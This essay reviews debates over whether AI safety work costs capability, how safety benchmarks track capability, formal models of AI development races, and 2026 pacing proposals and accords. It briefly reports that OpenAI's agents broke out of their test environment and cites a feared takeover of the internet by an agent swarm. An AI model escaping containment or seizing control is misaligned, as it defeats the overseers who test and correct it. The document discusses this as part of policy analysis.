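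The essay notes that GPT-4 is both far more useful and far more aligned than the raw model OpenAI built it from. Commenters questioned this baseline, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 both to help users and to refuse dangerous requests. To measure how much capability the refusal training took away, you would compare GPT-4 with a version trained only to help, which one commenter expected to be at least as capable. Another noted that even a method that raises capability has a cost if the lab could have gained more by spending the money elsewhere.

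Another objection is that alignment work could make AI more useful on average while a safe superintelligence remained much harder to build than a dangerous one, a difference the tax does not capture. The essay's defenders accepted this and said they welcome only methods whose safety and capability benefits a lab cannot separate. RLHF does not clearly meet that standard, because a lab can ask its raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm.

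### Improving the balance instead

Hendrycks and Mazeika give nearly the opposite advice. They prefer a method that improves only a safety metric to one that improves safety and general capability together. Greater intelligence can help a model avoid accidents but can also make it more destructive, so the overall effect of the second method is unclear. They recommend that researchers measure a method's effect on both safety and capability and show that it improves the balance between them, and that more cautious researchers aim for no gain in capability.

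They warn that using feedback to train a model to satisfy users' preferences about summaries or code partly means making it smarter, because users prefer smarter models. They suggest that a researcher could instead train on moral considerations and on things people value for their own sake, such as friendship and knowledge. Someone who wants truthful models could work on honesty, or on whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and leave accuracy itself to others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI come closer to following this advice in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to train beneficial traits directly, and report improvements across dozens of tests of aligned behaviour that extended beyond the training domains.

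Some researchers argue that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected problems can be studied without such models, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build more capable models. Christiano, by contrast, thinks it is hard to make progress on the harder problems until someone has implemented the basic solutions, even if those solutions are commercially useful.

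Hendrycks and Mazeika call a "safety vs. capabilities" framing counterproductive. They want a division of labour between the two kinds of research, like that between security engineers and other software engineers. They disagree with the AE Studio essay mainly about adoption. A method that improves only safety does little good if labs don't use it, whereas one that also improves capability may spread by itself.

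### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Improving the balance requires tests that can tell safety from capability. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues including Hendrycks and Mazeika, checked whether existing tests could. It used 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. The study rescaled each benchmark to the same mean and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it served as its general capability score.

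They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. A higher score on any of the safety benchmarks means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
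|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| TAP | Resisting automated jailbreaks | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −0.88 |

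For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its better scores on those benchmarks as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

The Brier score, a popular measure of calibration, can mislead because it also rewards accuracy. It averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and always reports 90% confidence, while another answers 60% correctly and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 and the second scores 0.24. Lower is better, so the first appears better calibrated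 when it is only more accurate. In one analysis of chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, against 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

These correlations concern the effect of capability on safety scores, so they do not show that safety research made any model more capable. A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is a real improvement. Ren and colleagues infer that the problems measured by such benchmarks will shrink as models grow, and that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that will not. The smaller correlations are also imprecise. With 26 models, a measured value of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7.

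The models in that study are now old, and later results on AI agents are mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) first found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and safety across 21 models. The correlation was 0.07 for 19 newer models and −0.16 for all 40. Among models from the same organisation, the correlation averaged close to zero, while equally capable models from different organisations differed in safety. This suggests that a developer's choices matter more than capability. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable models generally behaved more safely in long computer tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes several benchmarks in which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. None of these papers repeats the 2024 analysis on the same benchmarks, but together they are evidence against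 a fixed relationship between capability and safety.

### When a gain in both raises the risk

Safety and capability research can advance each other and still produce more dangerous technology. Suppose risk equals the harm a system could do if its safeguards failed, multiplied by the chance that they fail, which is now 10%. A safety-only method and a joint method both cut that chance to 8%, but the joint method also raises capability by 20%. The table sets today's risk at 100.

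| How potential harm grows with capability | Risk after the safety-only method | Risk after the joint method |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 80 | 80 |
| In proportion | 80 | 96 |
| With the square | 80 | 115 |
| With the cube | 80 | 138 |

In every row, the joint method makes the model more capable and its safeguards more reliable. In the last two rows, it also increases the risk. For example, if harm grows with the square of capability, a 20% gain in capability raises potential harm by 44% (1.2² = 1.44), and the risk becomes 100 × 1.44 × 0.8 = 115. To avoid raising the risk, the method would have to cut failures by 31% instead of 20%.

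Nobody knows which row is realistic. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help with weapon designs that GPT-2 could not produce. The bioweapons result in *Safetywashing* also shows that hazardous knowledge rises with capability. But that result is a correlation between rankings, so it doesn't measure how steeply hazardous knowledge rises or how much more harm people could do with it.

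In the milder cases, the joint method can reduce risk more than a safety-only method if more labs adopt it. Suppose all labs contribute equally to the risk and all adopt the joint method. If harm grows in proportion to capability, the joint method reduces risk more than a safety-only method that fewer than a fifth of labs adopt. If harm grows with the square of capability, the joint method is worse than doing nothing, and wider adoption increases the risk further. The argument for a negative tax therefore depends on how fast harm grows with capability as well as on what labs will adopt.

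The result also depends on whether labs would have gained the extra capability later anyway, a possibility the table leaves out. Suppose harm grows with the square of capability, and labs would have made the same 20% gain a year later without the joint method. With the method, risk is 115 instead of 100 in the first year. After that it is 115 instead of 144, because capability is the same either way but the safeguards are better. The lower risk offsets the first year's increase in a little over six months. Christiano's defence has this structure, provided that the early start produces better safeguards.

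The outcome is worse if the acceleration persists. If capability in every later year is 20% higher than it would have been, risk stays 15% higher too. Habryka's concern about new investment and new competitors suggests that the acceleration could persist, since both can keep raising capability long after the original technique has become common.

Acceleration can also weaken safeguards. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if new generations of models arrive twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each one for safety work. More capable models may make up for some of this lost time by doing safety research themselves, as Chen and colleagues' AI agents did when they invented alignment methods. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the possibility that automation will speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because safety is harder to measure.

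## What models of AI races assume about speed and safety

Economists and other researchers have built formal models of AI races to work out when competition makes developers careless about safety. Most assume that safety work slows a developer down or uses up resources, then derive how much safety competing developers will choose. A model that assumes this tradeoff can show that rivalry makes it worse, but establishing that the tradeoff exists takes experiments like those on the alignment tax.

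### Races where safety slows a developer by assumption

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model that much later work builds on. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as disaster.

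The trade-off is already in the score, and the model's result is how far teams will go. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, and one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e if the project succeeds, so the team gains εse/µ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, disaster becomes more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

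s = µ/(en)

or full safety if the right-hand side is 1 or more.

When two teams race with µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, both choose full safety. The technology is the same in all three cases, so only the teams' incentives explain the difference. The parameter µ describes the technology. When µ is large, capability matters more and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Doubling µ to 2 would also lead the two teams to choose full safety, even with enmity still at 1.

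*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) changes only the incentives in this model. Firms pledge in advance that the winner will donate part of its profits to good causes, which makes losing less painful. If the two teams with a 50% risk consider a donation 40% as bad as a disaster, a pledge of 62.5% of the prize halves their effective enmity, so both choose full safety. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.56, even though the winner gives most of the prize away. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, and it works only if they trust a suddenly very powerful winner to pay.

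In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) gave players a cruder choice in each round of a race: SAFE, which is slower and costs money, or UNSAFE, which is faster and free. Unsafe players have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains. Players tend to copy whoever is doing well.

Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, an unsafe player loses its prize with probability p, and the final prize matters far more than income along the way. If everyone is unsafe, they win prizes 1.5 times as quickly but keep them with probability 1 − p. They would do better if everyone were safe when 1.5(1 − p) is less than 1, which means p is above 0.33. But safe play spreads only at a much higher risk. A safe player gets half a prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets a whole prize against a safe rival and half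 against an unsafe one, 1.5 times as quickly, and keeps them with probability 1 − p. If both kinds of rival are equally common, adding the two cases gives 0.5 for safe play and 1.5 × 1.5 × (1 − p) for unsafe play, so safe play does better only when p is above 0.78.

Between 0.33 and 0.78, the players would all be better off playing safe, but they end up playing unsafe. Below 0.33 they do better by taking the risk, and above 0.78 they choose safety without regulation. These comparisons count only the players' own payoffs, so counting harm to outsiders would strengthen the case for safety below 0.33. When the final prize is very distant, players can instead choose safety where they would all gain more by taking risks. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found much less unsafe play when a few well-connected developers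 compete with many others than when everyone competes with everyone.

The game doesn't include a move that is both safe and fast, which would end this dilemma. Recent experiments also omit such a move. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares people with language models, a safe move advances a company by 1 step at a cost and an unsafe move advances it by 1.5. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives its main finding in its title. Such experiments can show how people respond to a trade-off between safety and speed, but the experimenters built that trade-off into the game.

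### Making the conflict adjustable

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, made the strength of the technical conflict a variable. Each developer buys computing power, or compute, and divides it between performance and safety:

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

Here p is the system's performance, and X_p and X_s are the compute spent on performance and on safety. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so s = 9 means nine to one, or a 90% chance. A and B measure how productive each kind of work is. The exponents α and β set how quickly the results grow with compute. At 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the result. (This α has nothing to do with the angle in Young's account.)

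The exponent θ measures how performance affects safety. If θ is 1, a 1% rise in performance lowers the safety odds by about 1%. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety. If θ is negative, a better-performing system is also safer for the same spending on safety.

If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, performance grows by a factor of 2^β and the safety odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, performance rises by 41% whatever θ is, while the safety odds rise if θ is below 1 and fall if it is above 1.

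| θ | Safety odds multiplied by | Chance of no disaster, if it was 90% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.68 | 93.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 91.5% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 90.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 88.3% |

At θ = 0.5, higher performance makes safety harder to achieve, but both still improve because the extra safety compute more than offsets the added difficulty. Safety falls only when θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many values and found that, among identical competitors, a higher price of compute raises safety only if θ exceeds this same threshold, and reduces safety if θ is below it.

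Even when θ is negative, safety and performance can conflict because work on them shares a budget. With θ = −0.5 and a fixed amount of compute, safety is greatest when a third of the compute goes to performance. Moving compute from safety to performance improves both until that point, after which it increases performance but reduces safety.

Jensen and colleagues illustrate a negative θ with self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. The example fits the equation poorly because buyers who demand safety give a developer an incentive to spend on it, while θ describes how much safety the spending produces. A better example would be a model that becomes good enough to help with its own safety research. The paper does not estimate θ for any real system.

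It also examines what happens when a government or supplier makes compute cheaper for one developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy always leads to a safe outcome, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer is free to be careful. A moderate subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often reduces safety, because its rivals may take more risks to keep up and its own extra care may not make up for that.

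### When rivals can watch and respond

Developers in the models of Armstrong and Jensen choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and react to each other. They do not choose how much safety work happens, because safety knowledge advances on its own at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' full speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. Speed therefore conflicts with safety only when it takes the leader's capability past that level, and progress up to it carries no risk.

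Suppose safety advances at half of full speed, and a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 when the firm runs at full speed and shrinks at a rate of 1 when its rival runs at full speed. If both firms race instead of keeping to the pace of safety, each one's profit grows faster by 0.5, which is half of 2 − 1. If the rival will race anyway, a leading firm that also races gains 1, which is half of 2. The outcome depends on how these gains compare with the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur once capability is ahead of safety, assumed constant here for simplicity.

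- Below 0.5, both firms race, because the extra growth is worth more to them than the risk.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable. Each firm is willing to pace if the other does, but neither wants to slow down against a rival that never will.
- Above 1, pacing is still stable but racing is not, since the leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival kept going.

In the middle case, both firms prefer pacing but lack confidence in each other, so it is not a prisoner's dilemma. Below 0.5, the firms have no conflict with each other and only outsiders have reason to object, so a rule would have to overcome both firms' wishes. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of disaster, and firms that cared about wider losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

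In an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh (*Racing to Ruin*, 2026), stopping is permanent, and a similar coordination problem arises when risk is high. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become self-enforcing. Faster news doesn't always help, because a firm that expects to hear quickly may wait for its rival to stop first.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, which seems to contradict these results, but the teams in their model cannot respond to what their rivals do. With two bitter rivals and µ = 1, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when everyone knows everyone's capabilities. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, and the average lead is a third of the range of possible capabilities. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead before its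 rival can react, so hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, and information is most useful while competitors can still act on it.

Other models are more pessimistic about whether danger will deter anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a nearly winner-takes-all race in which the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect a player's decision. Everyone suffers the same loss whoever causes it, so the loss cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the loss doesn't cancel out, because firms that pace together avoid the danger. The models differ on whether a developer's restraint makes the disaster less likely or only leaves someone else to cause it.

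Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Firms race in this way once there are more than a critical number of them. Giving each firm more resources makes development both safer and faster below that number, but more dangerous above it. One firm that credibly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down too.

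These models assume that speed and safety compete for resources, a trade-off that *Information Hazards in AI Races* calls "inherent". If the budget is fixed, a dollar spent on one can't be spent on the other, but that doesn't determine how much safety each dollar buys.

### Three labs and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies these incentives by modeling three labs in a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs' future profits. If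 there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chances.

Two incentives make the labs go faster than they would if they chose their speeds jointly. Each lab gains from a head start, although one of them wins the prize however fast they all go. Each lab also counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest. Gan removes these incentives one at a time and compares the results with a rule that sets the same research share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff.

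| Situation | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only (each lab counts all the danger it adds) | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Shared danger only (speed doesn't help win the prize) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

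(The 37 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the 3.1% share.)

The common rule cuts capability research almost to nothing, but the labs still finish because their compute doubles every six months. A rule that allowed only a year's delay would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on whether we remove the contest before or after making labs count the full danger. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes only 39%, for an average of 65%. The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger acts as if every benefit of speed, including the better chance of winning, were three times as large. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% of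 the gap when done first and 20% when done second, for an average of 44%. Whether commercial rivalry causes most of the danger therefore depends on how dangerous the race is to begin with.

Restraint by one lab lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves. If one lab cuts its research only slightly, its rivals slow down when the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and speed up when it is small.

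Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace without a speed limit if they all published their capability findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance all three labs at once, so a lab would weigh the whole danger against its own benefit from finishing sooner. This result assumes ideal publication. A delay would give the publisher a head start, private research would restore the reason to race, and foreign rivals could read the findings too. The result also doesn't explain why competing labs would agree to publish.

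These numbers all rest on scenario judgments rather than estimates, and the 18-month race is an input to the model, not a prediction. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed other inputs, such as the size of the prize, and then adjusted the value of a head start until racing labs would choose to spend 50% of their compute on research.

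The adjustment fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5–10%, though they did not cover a takeoff this fast. The model also assumes that safety knowledge grows during the delay. If it did not, going slower would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow the labs down.

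### When better safety research leads to faster racing

People sometimes respond to better protection by taking more risk, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation. It could undo some of the benefit of safety research, because a lab that feels safer has less reason to be cautious.

In Gan's model, a 25% increase in the productivity of safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same research share. Instead, they raise that share from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. Requiring more safety work has a similar effect. If every lab must devote 25% of its compute to safety, racing labs put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53.6%. With the same share devoted to safety under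 a common rule, the chance is 4.1%. Gan therefore does not expect the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to slow the race.

Compensation is only partial in these cases, so safety research still makes the race safer. Doubling the productivity of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 44% and shortens the takeoff period from 18 months to under 15. For someone who wants both speed and safety, this is an improvement in both, although a 44% chance of catastrophe is still high.

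Jensen and colleagues describe a case in which cheaper compute does net harm. It lowers the price of both safety and performance. When θ is greater than α/β, the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes.

In other models, teams do not offset better safety research by taking more risk, because the models represent that research differently. For Armstrong and colleagues, a method that lets teams add safety with less loss of speed is like a rise in µ, and teams choose more safety. Fudenberg and Koh treat progress in safety as raising the speed at which firms can advance without danger. In the example above, with a hazard of 0.6, both racing and pacing are stable when safety advances at half of full speed. At three-quarters of full speed, the two thresholds fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing is no longer stable, because firms that can already grow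 quickly without danger gain less by going faster. Safety research may therefore weaken the race if it lets labs stay safe at a higher speed, but encourage it if it only makes reckless speed less deadly.

### What would remain without rivals

One way to separate technical conflicts from incentives is to keep the technology in each model the same and remove the competition.

| Model | Technical or resource conflict, by assumption | Incentive to take more risk |
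|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety lowers a team's score | Enmity and the number of teams |
| Han and colleagues | Unsafe work is faster and cheaper | The faster player takes the prize |
| Jensen and colleagues | θ, and a shared compute budget | Better performance wins the contest |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Speed and safety share resources | Being first is valuable |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Danger begins above a safe speed | Profits depend on staying ahead |
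| Gan | Safety knowledge takes time to build | The contest and the shared danger |

A lone team in Armstrong's race would choose full safety because it would win anyway. All the risk in that model therefore comes from the incentives competition creates, even though safety slows development. But in *Racing to Ruin*, a monopolist still develops the technology until the added danger outweighs the added profit. Han's players also prefer a risky race to a safe one when setbacks are unlikely. In those cases, ending the rivalry would still leave a trade-off between safety and the benefits of speed.

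Gan's common rule also leaves a choice between speed and safety. It removes the incentive to outrun the other labs, but it makes the takeoff period 51 months longer, and the joint payoff doesn't count what customers lose by waiting. Better safety research can shorten that delay without adding danger, which an agreement between labs cannot do. By Gan's formula, making safety research twice as productive would shorten the takeoff period under the common rule from 69 months to about 40 and lower the chance of catastrophe from 5.8% to 3.5%.

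## Options between racing and stopping

The labs in Gan's model can give any share of their compute to capability research, but people arguing about AI policy often discuss only full speed and a halt. A rule between these extremes can limit how fast development goes (degree), let a lab proceed only if a model passes a test (condition), or stop one activity while the rest continue (scope).

### Degree, condition and scope

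A cap on research compute can be set at different levels. For example, a regulator might let each lab use at most 25% of its computing power for capability research, then lower the limit to 10% if the risks grew. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project favour such caps.

A condition might bar a lab from training a model beyond a given level of hacking ability until the lab's security could keep out a well-funded thief. Amodei, in a passage that Lifland quotes, favours blocking models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The test has to be one that some models pass and others fail, since otherwise the rule either leaves the race unchanged or amounts to a halt. Lifland agrees that the government should have the power to block models, but he sees no way to avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so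 immature. A compute cap requires fewer such calls because the regulator only has to measure computing power.

Amodei's proposed waiting period would bar a lab from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days after developing it. The aim is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. This ranges from models that write code for filtering data to models that build their successors with no human involved, and Amodei complains that people treat it as all or nothing. His waiting period is meant to draw a line between those extremes.

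One rule can combine degree, condition and scope. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, suggests a rule for checkpoints, the copies of a model that a lab saves during training. The lab would file a checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor, and for the next X days could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The degree is the length of the wait, which would start at 10 days and could later rise to 90. The condition is that the model is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. The scope is internal use, so training can continue.

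annawang considered blocking further training too, but decided against it. Labs would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better training methods would pile up during the wait.

### How the labs' own conditions changed

The first company safety frameworks made AI development conditional on safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 matched levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards, and committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI could release only models that rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could further develop only those that rated high or lower. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its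 risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

Later versions made some of these conditions depend on competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Outsiders can hold the company to less under this revision, but they learn more about its risks because it added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

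Such exceptions protect a careful lab from losing its place to a careless one, but they also make the promises fragile. If every lab has OpenAI's exception, one reckless release can free all the others from their requirements. Under Anthropic's version, labs in a close race might not have to slow down if nobody is sure who leads.

### From the September essay to the November delay

By the summer of 2026, people inside the labs were asking for rules that did not depend on one company's restraint. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing for cyberattack, biological weapon and loss-of-control risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in July and eventually gathered 1,386 names. It asked only for the tools to slow the growth of capability without stopping it, so people could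 sign it without wanting to use those tools yet. One comment published with the petition warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further in September and called for a slowdown, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. Second, after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, he feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. In 2023, he had seen little point in a pause because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. With current models to study, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

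He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each lab gives independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

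Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had disagreed two days earlier.

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his new name for AI) together with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them independently, and a committee of independent directors oversees everything and makes sure the company fixes problems. The companies also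 agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on speed. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start" when speaking to reporters, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. Huang said that trust and innovation do not conflict because safety is how companies earn trust, which is easy to agree with when the safety measures do not require anyone to slow down.

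Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, proposed a US law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The first three would make checks like those in the accord compulsory, and the last two would add limits on speed, which the accord lacks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas.

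He also announced steps Anthropic would take without waiting for a law. It would extend the six-week pretraining delay, which ran from November to January, if necessary. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to alignment and related projects. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research.

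### How much time the delays buy

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much these measures would delay various milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also uses the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so the two sets of results are not independent.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
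|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work | 126 days |

Repeated waits can add up to a delay longer than any one of them. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the older model do only what they could have done in 30 days with the new one, so the next model arrives 30 days late, and after four generations the total is 120 days. But a one-time pretraining delay doesn't accumulate this way. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the company can start in January with better methods than it had in November, which recovers most of the lost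 time. Lifland thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate.

Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. He and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is talking about Anthropic's place in the race and Lifland is talking about when dangerous capabilities arrive. The delay is a poor way to gain time, since it could hurt the company a lot commercially and give everyone else less than an extra week. A better reason for it is that the next model would have stronger security and alignment methods from its first day of training, a benefit that an estimate of arrival dates doesn't measure.

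None of these measures, not even the 60-day wait, comes near the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

### China, a full halt and reputation

Critics of pacing say it would hand the lead to China. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) describes two ways to win the AI race, which are to reach superintelligence first or to own the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it if something goes wrong. China already leads in such models, and people downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months.

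Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Whether that advantage is enough depends on how long the slowdown lasts. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If Chinese labs kept their pace, a delay of 126 days would use up about a third of a 12-month lead or two-thirds of a 6-month one. A delay of a year or two would use up the whole lead, so it would require China's agreement or some way to slow Chinese labs too. By early October, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

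Leavy's point about open-weight models needs a different answer because it concerns what a lab may release. A rule can exempt models below a certain level of capability, as annawang's would. The objection then applies only to the most capable open models, where it matters most that a dangerous model can't be withdrawn.

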